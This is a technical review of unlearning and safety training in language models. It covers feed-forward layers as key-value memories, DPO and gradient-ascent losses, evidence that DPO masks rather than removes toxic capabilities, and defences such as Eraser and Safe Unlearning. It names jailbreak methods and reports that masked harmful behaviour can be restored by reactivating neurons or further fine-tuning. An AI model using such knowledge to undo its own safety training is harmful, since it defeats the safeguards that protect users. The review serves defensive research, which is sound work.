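# Token-level unlearning of harmful outputs through the feed-forward layers of language models

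## Feed-forward layers, refusal training and unlearning

Token-level unlearning changes a trained language model so that it stops producing particular harmful words. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Developers usually make a model safe by training it to refuse harmful requests, but this training often fails against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get harmful answers anyway. Some researchers therefore look for the parts of the network that make harmful words probable and change the weights there.

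The approach mostly targets the feed-forward layers, which hold about two thirds of the parameters of a typical transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It assumes that we can tell which part of a layer raises the probability of a given word, and that lowering the probability of well-chosen words makes the model's answers less harmful. The first assumption has reasonable support, at least in small models. The second is much less certain, partly because people use "unlearning" for several different goals and measure them with scores that can look good for reasons unrelated to those goals.

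### How a transformer picks the next token

A transformer first turns each token of the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers, or vector (768 numbers in the smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019). This vector then passes through a stack of blocks, each with two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier positions in the text. The feed-forward layer, also called the FFN or MLP, then works on each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector rather than replacing it, and the running total at a position is called the residual stream.

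After the last block, the model takes the dot product of the final vector with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when the vectors point the same way. The result for token $w$ is its logit $z_w$, and the softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

$$p(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

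The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. The model draws a token from these probabilities or takes the most likely one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

A word can be traced through the model because the final vector is a sum. A token's logit therefore splits into separate contributions from the original embedding, each attention layer and each feed-forward layer.

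### Keys, values and the words they promote

The feed-forward contribution splits further. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading each layer as a kind of memory with thousands of entries, one per neuron. Every neuron has two vectors of weights. Its key vector $k_i$ decides when it activates: the layer takes the dot product of the key with the incoming vector $x$ and passes the result through a simple function $f$, which in the classic version sets negative numbers to zero. This gives the activation coefficient $m_i$. The neuron's value vector $v_i$ is what it adds to the residual stream, scaled by that coefficient. Leaving out constant bias terms, the layer computes

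$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i = \sum_i m_i v_i$$

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) shows that neuron $i$ adds $m_i\,(e_w \cdot v_i)$ to the logit of token $w$, where $e_w$ is the token's embedding. This makes the token more probable if the number is positive and less probable if it is negative. While $m_i$ depends on the prompt, $e_w \cdot v_i$ depends only on the weights, so anyone who has them can list the words a neuron promotes without running the model. *SafeLLM* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the full product, $m_i\,(e_w \cdot v_i)$, as its score for tracing a harmful word.

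A made-up example with a vocabulary of two tokens shows the size of the effect. Both tokens start with the same logit, and one neuron activates with a coefficient of 2.

| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Logit before | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Dot product with the value vector | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Contribution (dot product × 2) | +1.6 | −0.4 |
| Logit after | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Probability before | 0.50 | 0.50 |
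| Probability after | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The gap between the logits is now 2, which makes token A about 7.4 times as probable as token B. On another prompt, the same neuron might have a coefficient of 0.5, which would give token A a probability of 0.62. To make token A less likely, an editor could change the key so that the neuron doesn't activate, or the value so that its activation no longer favours A.

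To see what real keys respond to, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model and showed human annotators the 25 text fragments that activated each one most. The annotators found at least one recurring pattern for every key, though in the lower layers it was often just a shared last word. The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, a value vector's top token matched the word that followed the fragment that most activated its key up to 3.5% of the time, which is rare but far above chance (0.0004%). In layers 1 to 10, the match rate was close to zero.

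Geva and colleagues were more optimistic about the lower layers in their 2022 paper, but they used a looser test. They asked whether the top 30 tokens of a value vector share a theme. In GPT-2, annotators could tie 37% of these tokens to a theme, against 16% for random vectors. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared these neurons with sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks that researchers train to break a model's activity into readable pieces, and found the neurons nearly as interpretable.

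A bigger obstacle to deleting a word is that many neurons contribute to a layer's output at once. In the 16-layer model, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top token was different from the top token of every single neuron in it. The combined output can therefore produce a harmful word that is not the top token of any one neuron. The dot-product score also measures only a neuron's direct effect on the output, not how later layers may respond to the changed residual stream.

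Still, the projection is good enough to steer a model. Geva and colleagues picked ten value vectors in GPT-2 that promote words like "safe" and "thank", and held their coefficients at 3. On 1,225 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, though the text became somewhat less fluent. For comparison, a plain filter that blocked every word on a banned list only reduced the share to 46.9%. The filter cut profane completions by 38% but barely changed the share of threatening ones, which went from 16.4% to 16.3%, presumably because a threat can usually be made without a banned word. Although the filter acts on the output and not the weights, any method that decides what is harmful one word at a time could have the same problem.

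### Losses over whole responses

Most safety training defines a loss, a number to be minimised, and the optimiser changes whichever weights reduce it, without examining individual neurons. Three losses recur in this literature.

The simplest is supervised refusal training. Take a harmful request $x$ and a refusal $r$ with tokens $r_1, \dots, r_T$. The loss is

$$L_{\text{refusal}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(r_t \mid x, r_{<t})$$

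where $r_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Making this small means making each token of the refusal probable, given the ones before it.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses a pair of responses, here a refusal $r$ and a harmful answer $h$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback:

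$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(r \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(r \mid x)} - \log\frac{p(h \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(h \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this training, $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the gap counts. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the bracket is one sum over the refusal's tokens minus another over the harmful answer's. Each training step pushes up the log-probabilities of the refusal's tokens and pushes down those of the harmful answer's tokens, weighting all the tokens in the pair by one common factor.

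That factor shrinks as the gap between the two responses widens. In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) see this as a weakness for safety, because the DPO loss can be low when the harmful answer has become unlikely but the refusal has not become very likely.

Gradient ascent drops the refusal and pushes the harmful answer down:

$$L_{\text{ascent}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(h_t \mid x, h_{<t})$$

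Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, argued for gradient ascent on grounds of cost, since it needs only examples of bad answers and nobody has to write good ones. However, the logarithm has no lower bound, so the loss can keep falling long after the answer has become improbable. In their tests on OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, the harmful training answers had become extremely improbable after about 200 batches, but the model still gave harmful answers. It had apparently become less likely to produce those particular texts without losing the ability to write others like them. The harmful answers stopped only after about 1,000 batches, and by then the model was replying with whitespace. Plain gradient ascent could also turn its answers to harmless questions into nonsense, so the full method adds a term that keeps the model close to its original behaviour on normal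 prompts.

### Weighting and selecting tokens

All three losses weight every token of a response equally, so "the" in a refusal counts as much as "cannot", but what the model learns is much less even. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that the safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Starting the base model's replies with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%, even though that model has had no safety training. Safety training seems to mainly affect the first few tokens, where the trained and untrained models' predictions differ most. Once a reply had begun some other way, the trained models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over half.

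The sums above help explain this. A token that the model already expects contributes very little to the gradient, which the optimiser uses to change the weights. After "I cannot", even a base model can finish the refusal, so it learns almost nothing from the later tokens. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this for both supervised training and DPO in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. Their proof assumes that the model is nearly certain of each later token, but the two Llama models they measured were considerably less certain, so the result explains a tendency rather than a strict rule.

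*ShallowDefend* (2026), from October, still treats the problem as a known property of current models. However, the evidence does not establish that safety training only filters the first few words. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that this evidence comes from selected models and settings, and that finding a localised refusal mechanism does not show what the rest of the training did.

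The obvious fix is to stop treating tokens alike. Put a weight $w_t$ on each one:

$$L_{\text{weighted}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t \log p(r_t \mid x, r_{<t})$$

With every weight at 1, this is ordinary refusal training. Selecting tokens means setting some weights to 1 and the rest to 0. The same weighting works on a harmful answer with the sign of the loss reversed, where it also helps protect the model's other abilities. If only 5 tokens in a 100-token answer are harmful, plain gradient ascent also lowers the probability of the other 95, which the model needs for everything else.

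Such methods can go wrong in how they choose the weights. Zhao and colleagues base each token's weight on the ratio of its probability in a safer model to its probability in a reference model. In the simplest version of their formula, a refusal token with probability 0.6 in the safer model and 0.1 in the reference gets a weight of 6, while a token with equal probability in both gets 1. Their method gives high weights to refusal words such as "Sorry", so this part of it is a more targeted form of refusal training rather than unlearning.

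Even with a well-weighted loss, the optimiser can change any weight in the network. Methods that edit feed-forward layers also choose where to make the change, and they need the key-value account of those layers to make that choice.

### Three aims under one name

A developer who reports that a model has "unlearned" how to answer a harmful question could mean that the model now refuses the question, that the words of the answer have become improbable, or that the model no longer has the knowledge. Papers often shift between these meanings, although they describe different results.

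Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that start with a precise forget set, the training data whose influence is to be removed, and produce a model roughly indistinguishable from one trained from scratch without that data. Refusal training does not aim at this, and neither does gradient ascent, which they classify as suppression of output likelihood. They also argue that harmful behaviour fits this definition poorly, because what counts as harmful is a policy decision. If a model should forget how to help with bomb-making, someone must decide how much ordinary chemistry it should also forget.

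Some examples suggest that their complaint is fair. *DualOptim+* (2026) describes safety alignment as a special case of unlearning that aims to "eliminate unsafe knowledge", but sets it up as standard fine-tuning on 2,000 safety instructions mixed with 20,000 ordinary ones, to make the model decline unsafe questions. Li and colleagues promise "irreversible forgetting", but their evidence consists of attack success rates and the probability the model assigns to harmful text. Zhao and colleagues do separate refusal from unlearning, but their unlearning loss, negative preference optimisation, is a milder relative of gradient ascent that Yoon and colleagues also count as suppression.

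Yao and colleagues say they want to stop the harmful answers, not match a retrained model, which would be far too expensive to build. Stopping those answers may be all that matters to a company running a chatbot. The survey *SoK* (2025) also calls suppression the more pragmatic option, since full erasure is hard to guarantee.

The difference matters when someone attacks the model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) ranks the possible outcomes by which attackers they withstand. Suppression withstands people who can only send ordinary prompts. Next comes knowledge that training has weakened but an attacker can partly recover. True forgetting would withstand even people who have the weights, and the survey calls that an open challenge for large models. The absence of harmful output does not show which outcome training has achieved. For instance, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic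 Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, found that DPO made GPT-2 less toxic but left the value vectors for toxic words in place.

Editing a value vector goes further than that, since it changes the weights that promote the word, but it still falls short of removing knowledge. Geva and colleagues said that their own intervention changes how strongly information shows up in the output, not the information itself.

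### What the scores leave out

The main metric in jailbreak research is the attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of harmful prompts that obtain a harmful answer. A judge, usually a classifier or another language model, decides which answers count as harmful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how much ASR depends on choices unrelated to the model's safety, namely the prompts, the judge, the sampling settings and the number of tries. Two papers that both report ASR may therefore have measured quite different things. For example, an attack that works 1% of the time has an ASR of about 40% if the attacker gets 50 independent tries and any success counts.

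A low ASR also does not mean the answers are good. With gradient ascent, Yao and colleagues cut OPT-1.3B's rate of harmful answers on the training prompts from 47% to 1%, but the answers were mostly whitespace or strings of junk. They regard this as a success because their method uses no examples of good answers. A judge that checks only for harm would also score it as a success. A lower score does not always mean better forgetting, either. As Yoon and colleagues note, a model that had never seen the forget set might still get some answers partly right, so a model that refuses everything can score "better" than the one it is meant to imitate.

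Perplexity measures how improbable a model finds a text. For a text of $T$ tokens it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right)$$

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. How to interpret the number depends on the text being scored. An edited model should keep a low perplexity on ordinary text, because a rise suggests that the edit damaged its command of language. When a separate model scores the edited model's output, a low value suggests fluent writing. On harmful text, the goal is a high value, which SafeLLM uses as a sign of suppression.

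Each use has a limitation. Fluent text can be irrelevant to the prompt. When Yao and colleagues also trained OPT-1.3B to give unrelated answers to harmful prompts, its replies to those prompts scored as more fluent than the original model's. Repetitive nonsense can also get a misleading score, so they marked the score "not meaningful" whenever a single repeated character made up more than 80% of the text.

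Perplexity on harmful text is limited as a measure of unlearning because it is an average over one particular wording. Making a single token in a 100-token answer a hundred million times less probable raises the answer's perplexity by only about 20%. A model that guessed uniformly among 32,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 32,000, so a perplexity in the millions means that the model gives the text a lower probability than random guessing would. Neither a small rise nor a very high value shows whether the model would give the same information in other words, as it could in the OPT-1.3B run at 200 batches.

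The false refusal rate is the percentage of harmless prompts that a model refuses. Researchers often measure it on XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous. The false refusal rate detects the easiest way to get a low attack success rate, which is to refuse nearly everything, but it does not detect bad answers to harmless questions. A model that replied to every prompt with a blank line would have an attack success rate of zero and, if the judge looks for refusals, a false refusal rate of zero too. Only a test of answer quality would reveal the problem.

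## How preference training reduces toxic words in GPT-2

In January 2024, Lee and colleagues used DPO to make GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) write less toxic text, then compared its weights before and after. "Toxic" here mostly meant swearing, insults and sexual language. Training more than halved the toxicity score but left the neurons that promote toxic words almost unchanged. Later work found that these neurons explain only a small part of what DPO does, so editing a few of them directly may not achieve much.

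### Finding the toxic neurons

GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers with 4,096 feed-forward neurons each, or about 98,000 in total. To find the neurons that promote toxic words, Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal vectors. They ran 561,808 comments, each labelled toxic or non-toxic, through the model and averaged the final residual stream over each comment's positions. The probe is a single vector whose dot product with that average separates the two kinds of comment. It correctly classified 94% of comments held back from training.

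The probe has 1,024 numbers, the same as a value vector, so Lee and colleagues could compare the two using cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The team treated the 128 value vectors most similar to the probe as toxic, and got similar results with sets of other sizes. These vectors promote different kinds of toxic language. For example, one promotes swear words and another promotes words like "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

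To check that the vectors affect toxicity, they subtracted one at a time from the final residual stream as the model generated text. They used 1,199 prompts that tend to draw out extremely toxic text and scored the output for toxicity with Perspective API, an automated tool. The original model scored 0.453. Subtracting the most toxic value vector reduced this to 0.305, and subtracting the probe reduced it to 0.245, with a small rise in perplexity on Wikipedia text. Subtracting a vector is a stronger intervention than switching a neuron off, because it pushes the text away from toxicity even when the neuron is inactive.

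Lee and colleagues also followed one swear word through the network, using 295 prompts after which GPT-2 would have produced it. They converted the residual stream into token probabilities at each stage, as if the model had ended there. The layers that raised the word's probability most were all feed-forward layers. This supports the idea that a harmful word can be traced to a layer, although they tested only one word in one small model.

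### How DPO bypasses them

Lee and colleagues built 24,576 pairs of texts for DPO training, each starting with a sentence from Wikipedia. The preferred continuation came from GPT-2 alone, and the rejected one came from GPT-2 steered towards the probe's toxic direction by a second technique. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs. The toxicity score fell to 0.208, and perplexity rose from 21.7 to 23.3. Lee and colleagues used the same probe to shape the rejected texts and to pick out the toxic neurons, so they were likely to find some connection between the two.

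The weights had barely moved. Every parameter vector kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its old value, including the keys and values of the toxic neurons. What fell was the toxic neurons' activation. Lee and colleagues explain this as follows:

1. DPO slightly changes a great many value vectors in the layers before a toxic neuron.
2. Most of those earlier neurons are inactive on any given prompt, but GPT-2's activation function (GELU) gives an inactive neuron a small negative coefficient, not exactly zero. Each one therefore still adds a little of its value vector, with the sign reversed.
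3. These small additions combine to move the residual stream away from the toxic neuron's key, so the toxic neuron activates less.

A made-up example shows how tiny changes can be enough. Suppose the residual stream has a dot product of 0.5 with a toxic neuron's key, which GELU turns into a coefficient of 0.35. Suppose also that 4,000 earlier neurons have a coefficient of −0.1 each, and that training changes their value vectors so that each one's dot product with the toxic key rises by 0.002. The total effect on the toxic neuron's input is

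$$4000 \times (-0.1) \times 0.002 = -0.8$$

The input drops from 0.5 to −0.3, and the coefficient drops from 0.35 to about −0.11. The neuron now slightly suppresses the words it used to promote, even though its weights haven't changed.

Lee and colleagues call this bypassing. The weights can still promote the toxic word, but the usual prompts no longer activate them. Removal would change the weights so that they no longer promote the word at all. Because DPO only bypasses the weights, toxicity returned to 0.458, about where it started, once Lee and colleagues made the toxic neurons easier to activate. They suspected that DPO makes small changes across many weights because it penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour. They also asked whether a more robust method could eliminate the toxic regions, perhaps by updating only the weights responsible for the unwanted output. Methods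 that edit activation pathways are attempts to do roughly that.

### Most of the reduction comes from other neurons

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2025, first released in November 2024), Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, tested how much of DPO's effect the toxic neurons explain. They repeated the training on GPT-2 Medium and three larger models, then used activation patching. In each original model, they set the coefficients of the toxic neurons to their average values after DPO and changed nothing else. If DPO worked mainly by lowering those coefficients, this should have reproduced most of the drop in toxicity.

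It did not. The table gives the scores after patching the 256 neurons most similar to each model's toxicity probe. These scores come from Detoxify, a different automated scorer, so the GPT-2 numbers differ from those above.

| Model | Original | After DPO | Toxic neurons patched | Share of DPO's reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |
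| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |

Yang and colleagues also tried a stricter definition, counting only neurons with a recognisably toxic word among their top ten tokens. GPT-2 had 59 of these and the larger models had between 3 and 14. In the larger models, they explained less than 2% of the reduction. Estimates of the share vary with the method, but all are well below half. *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, an early version of the work, reported 31.8% after switching the toxic neurons off, while Yang, in *Toxic Neurons Aren't Enough to Explain DPO*, measured contributions along the probe and found 4.9%.

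The rest of the effect is spread over much of the network. Yang and colleagues looked at all the neurons that pushed the residual stream less towards toxicity after DPO than before, and sorted them into four groups. A neuron's group depends on whether its value vector points towards or away from toxicity, and on whether its coefficient was positive or negative before training.

| Value vector points | Coefficient before DPO | Change in coefficient | Share in GPT-2 Medium | Share in Llama-3.1-8B |
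|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | Positive | Lower | 6.9% | 25.4% |
| Towards toxicity | Negative | Lower | 39.1% | 24.4% |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | Higher | 3.2% | 24.6% |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | Higher | 50.9% | 25.5% |

Lee and colleagues' explanation covers only the top row. The groups are less of a discovery than they may seem, because the "change" column follows almost automatically from how Yang and colleagues selected the neurons. The value vectors hardly changed, so a neuron that points towards toxicity can contribute less of it only if its coefficient falls.

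The patching results are better evidence. Patching all of the roughly 4,000 neurons in the top row for GPT-2 reproduces 41% of DPO's reduction, while patching all of the roughly 61,000 for Llama reproduces only 3%. Patching all four groups lowers the score to 0.139 in GPT-2 and 0.138 in Mistral, which is below DPO's scores, and to 0.278 in Llama and 0.260 in Gemma, which is slightly above them.

The four groups benefit from leaving out the neurons that DPO shifted towards toxicity. In each model, between 52% and 58% of the neurons shifted away from toxicity, and nearly all the others shifted towards it. When Yang and colleagues patched only the neurons that shifted towards toxicity, GPT-2's toxicity score rose from 0.545 to 0.853. DPO's benefit is therefore what remains after two large, opposite effects mostly cancel. Yang and colleagues also found almost no correlation between how toxic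 a neuron's value vector is and how much its coefficient changed, so DPO does not seem to single out the toxic neurons.

The distinction between bypassing and removing harmful capabilities still holds after the reanalysis. DPO barely changed the value vectors in any of the four models, and Yang and colleagues describe the harmful capabilities as "thinly masked". But the new explanation is that the masking involves most of the network, not just a detour around a few neurons.

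### Editing a shared direction

DPO adjusts the toxic neurons only slightly, but someone editing the weights could switch them off completely. In *GloSS over Toxicity*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2025) simulated this in GPT-2 Medium by suppressing the neurons' activations. Toxicity fell by less than 0.08 from a starting score of 0.480, and suppressing more neurons sometimes made it rise again. Amplifying the same neurons quickly increased toxicity, so they can evidently produce toxic text. But the model can also produce it without them, because many other neurons have small components in the same direction that add up.

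Neurons are also hard to classify as toxic or non-toxic. Yang and colleagues tried splitting toxicity in GPT-2 into three directions, roughly swearing, milder insults and sexual terms. About 75% of the value vectors they examined pointed towards toxicity along at least one of these directions and away from it along another. Deleting such a neuron could make one kind of toxic language less likely and another more likely.

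Duan and colleagues' alternative is to edit the direction that the neurons share. They feed the model 500 pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts, and look for the directions in which each feed-forward layer's outputs differ most. They then keep the directions whose top tokens overlap most with a list of banned words, and combine them into a small set of perpendicular directions $d_1, \dots, d_n$ of length 1. Finally, they subtract from each value vector whatever part of it lies along these directions:

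$$v_i' = v_i - \sum_{j=1}^{n} (d_j \cdot v_i)\, d_j$$

After this edit, the neuron cannot push the residual stream along any $d_j$, however strongly it activates. This is removal in Lee and colleagues' sense, at least for the directions the method finds and the layers it edits. The method needed only 4 of 1,024 directions in GPT-2 and 45 of 4,096 in Mistral-7B.

The edit reduced toxicity from 0.480 to 0.208 in GPT-2 and from 0.425 to 0.271 in Mistral. It also worked on GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and OPT-6.7B, though less well on OPT, where toxicity fell only from 0.465 to 0.352. Removing random directions had little effect, so the choice of directions matters. DPO did worse in all four models, but the comparison used a weak version of it. Duan and colleagues trained it on only 2,000 pairs, and it reduced toxicity in GPT-2 only to 0.363.

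Editing so many neurons can badly damage a model. When Duan and colleagues applied the edit to Mistral from layer 2 onwards, its perplexity rose from 7.5 to 231.7. When they started at layer 3, it rose only to 9.7. Anyone editing feed-forward layers therefore has to choose the layers carefully, even after finding the right direction.

Yang and colleagues matched or beat DPO's toxicity score in all four models without changing any weights. While the model ran, they adjusted the coefficients of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, lowering them for neurons that point towards toxicity and raising them for neurons that point away. However, the models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences then overlapped less with the real text, most clearly in Llama, where the overlap score fell from 0.225 to 0.196, compared with 0.221 under DPO.

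### From swear words to harmful instructions

These experiments cover models of up to 8 billion parameters, but they all measure toxic language. A swear word is offensive almost anywhere, but instructions for making a weapon, like the threats that Geva and colleagues' word filter missed, can consist entirely of ordinary words, so a toxicity scorer might well rate them as harmless. The models were also mostly base models, which do not normally refuse requests. The results give good reason to doubt that a handful of neurons controls harmful output, but they do not show where a modern chatbot's ability to answer dangerous questions is located.

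Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, come closer to that question. They studied Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, all in versions trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. Instead of looking for neurons that promote particular words, they collected harmful answers from a jailbroken copy of each model and scored every individual weight $w$ by

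$$I(w) = w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $L$ is the negative log-probability of the whole harmful answer. Setting $w$ to zero changes $L$ by roughly $-I(w)$, so a strongly negative score means the weight helps produce the answer. The researchers set the weights with the most negative scores to zero, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

Removing only 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, about 40,000 to 80,000 in the Llama model, made the models' answers much less harmful under several kinds of jailbreak. Removing weights chosen using one type of harm, such as malware, also reduced other types, such as hate speech. Removing random weights of similar size, or the next-highest-scoring weights, did not have the same effect.

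This does not necessarily contradict the finding that a few toxic neurons are not enough, even though the 128 toxic value vectors in GPT-2 contain over 130,000 weights, a larger share of a much smaller model. One difference is that Lee and colleagues chose neurons because they resemble a toxicity probe, while Orgad and colleagues chose weights by their estimated effect on harmful answers. Those weights are spread across many layers and include attention as well as feed-forward weights. Safety training probably matters too. Orgad and colleagues found that harmful answers were much harder to separate from ordinary abilities in base models, and in one family of models, OLMo-3-7B, the separation only went beyond refusal once DPO began. They can't fully rule out that extra training of any kind would do the same.

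A small edit can suppress harmful answers in a larger model, but this result does not show that one harmful word can be traced to one layer, because the loss covers the whole answer. The edit also made the models follow instructions less well and refuse more harmless requests, including ordinary questions about financial advice. More frequent refusals did not fully explain the drop in harm, since harmful answers stayed rare even when Orgad and colleagues prevented the models from refusing. The models then often produced incoherent text instead.

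Setting weights to zero left most of the knowledge behind the harmful answers intact. The edited models could still recognise harmful requests and explain why they were harmful. Further training on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, although some of these had the right form but no usable content.

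## Unlearning whole harmful answers: Eraser, Safe Unlearning and CKU

Orgad and colleagues used harmful answers to decide which weights to delete. The earlier defences Eraser, Safe Unlearning and Constrained Knowledge Unlearning (CKU) instead train the model on such answers to make each whole answer less probable, without singling out its harmful words. All three also reduced the success of some jailbreaks absent from their training data, so the same result from a token-level method would not show that choosing tokens helps. The tests used open models from 2023 and 2024, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

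### Eraser: gradient ascent with a stopping point

Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Eraser*, started with the safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat. They took 520 harmful questions from AdvBench, a common test set, and had an uncensored public model answer them. They assumed that different answers to a question are similar enough for forgetting one to weaken the others. Eraser applies gradient ascent to these answers. Since jailbreaks usually surround a question with other text, it also adds random text before and after each question, and changes that text in every round of training. The full loss is

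$$L = \max(0,\; \gamma + L_f) + L_h + L_r$$

Here $L_f$ is the gradient ascent loss, which falls as the harmful answers become less probable. Once it reaches $-\gamma$, the first term is zero and no longer affects the weights, so training doesn't keep lowering $L_f$ indefinitely, as plain gradient ascent does. Lu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 2. If they averaged the loss over tokens, as they probably did given how small this value is, the first term stops making the harmful answers less probable once a typical token in them has a probability of about 0.14.

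The other two terms protect the model's existing behaviour. $L_h$ trains the model to match the original model's next-token probabilities on answers to harmless questions about things named in the harmful answers, such as chemicals. GPT-3.5 listed these things, and templates turned them into questions about what each one is and does. Lu and colleagues added this term because a model that had unlearned bomb-making with $L_f$ alone could no longer list specific uses for potassium nitrate, which is also a fertiliser, while the original model listed nine. $L_r$ does the same for the original model's refusals of the harmful questions.

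Eraser fine-tunes the model with LoRA, a lightweight method that learns small additions to existing weight matrices. It doesn't first locate where the model stores harmful knowledge.

The attack success rate for AIM, a popular role-play jailbreak, fell from 19.6% to 0.6%. For PAP, which rewrites requests to make them more persuasive, it fell from 67.3% to 8.8%, and on 417 reworded questions about the same topics from 77.0% to 8.2%. Average accuracy on seven ordinary benchmarks hardly changed. Refusal training did about as well as Eraser on the AdvBench questions against three attacks, but its training data included successful prompts from those attacks. The refusal-trained model also refused 49% of 150 harmless questions about harmful topics, such as the legal risks of a crime, compared with 9% for Eraser and 8% for the original model.

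Lu and colleagues also ran a control in which they replaced the harmful answers with random tokens and trained on $L_f$ alone. This still reduced AIM's success rate to 5.4%, but the model lost about two points of benchmark accuracy. They suggest that it had become worse at following instructions in general, including harmful ones. When they restored the two protective terms, accuracy recovered and AIM's success rate rose to 19.0%. So the content of the harmful answers matters for Eraser's result, at least against AIM, the only attack they tested in this control.

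### Safe Unlearning: 100 questions and no jailbreaks

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Unlearning*, mainly worked with Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, two models from 2023 with weak safety training. They took 100 questions from AdvBench. For each question, an uncensored model wrote 20 harmful answers, of which they kept the five that overlapped least, and ChatGPT wrote one refusal. They added 500 ordinary questions with answers from GPT-4, but no jailbreak prompts. The loss again has three parts:

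$$L = L_g + \gamma L_s + \alpha L_h$$

$L_g$ is an ordinary supervised loss on the helpful answers, and $L_s$ is the same loss on the refusals. The constants $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ set how much the other terms count. $L_h$ is the unlearning term, which for a harmful answer $h$ to question $x$ is

$$L_h = -\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{p(h \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(h \mid x)}\right)$$

This is negative preference optimisation, the milder relative of gradient ascent. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by

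$$\frac{\beta\, p(h \mid x)^{\beta}}{p(h \mid x)^{\beta} + p_{\text{ref}}(h \mid x)^{\beta}}$$

With $\beta = 1$, this factor starts at 0.5 and falls to about 0.001 once the answer is a thousand times less probable than it was. Training therefore slows down by itself, without a fixed threshold. As in DPO, the same factor applies to every token of the answer. *JPU* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) classes both Eraser and Safe Unlearning as global methods, meaning they don't select particular parameters to change.

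For the main test, Zhang and colleagues combined 317 new harmful questions from the GPTFuzzer and WildAttack collections with 20 jailbreak prompts. They used a classifier to judge the answers. The table shows the attack success rates, along with the false refusal rate on XSTest.

| Model | Training | GPTFuzzer | WildAttack | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | None added | 82.6% | 84.0% | 8.0% |
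| | Refusal training | 68.6% | 68.6% | 30.0% |
| | DPO | 11.9% | 11.0% | 37.2% |
| | Safe Unlearning | 4.4% | 5.2% | 24.0% |
| Mistral-7B | None added | 79.8% | 78.3% | 3.6% |
| | Refusal training | 38.5% | 34.6% | 26.4% |
| | DPO | 14.5% | 12.7% | 13.2% |
| | Safe Unlearning | 6.9% | 5.7% | 19.6% |

For the comparison with refusal training, Zhang and colleagues removed $L_h$ and kept the other two terms, so the comparison isolates the effect of $L_h$. Refusal-trained Vicuna gave harmful answers to less than 2% of the new questions when they came without a jailbreak, but to more than two thirds when they came with one. Making harmful answers less likely accounted for most of the difference between the methods. DPO, which also does this, came much closer to Safe Unlearning than refusal training did.

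Training on just 20 questions reduced Vicuna's rate on the jailbroken GPTFuzzer questions to 7.7%. Llama-2-7B-Chat, which was trained on about 100,000 safety examples, had a rate of 21.9% with a safety instruction in its prompt.

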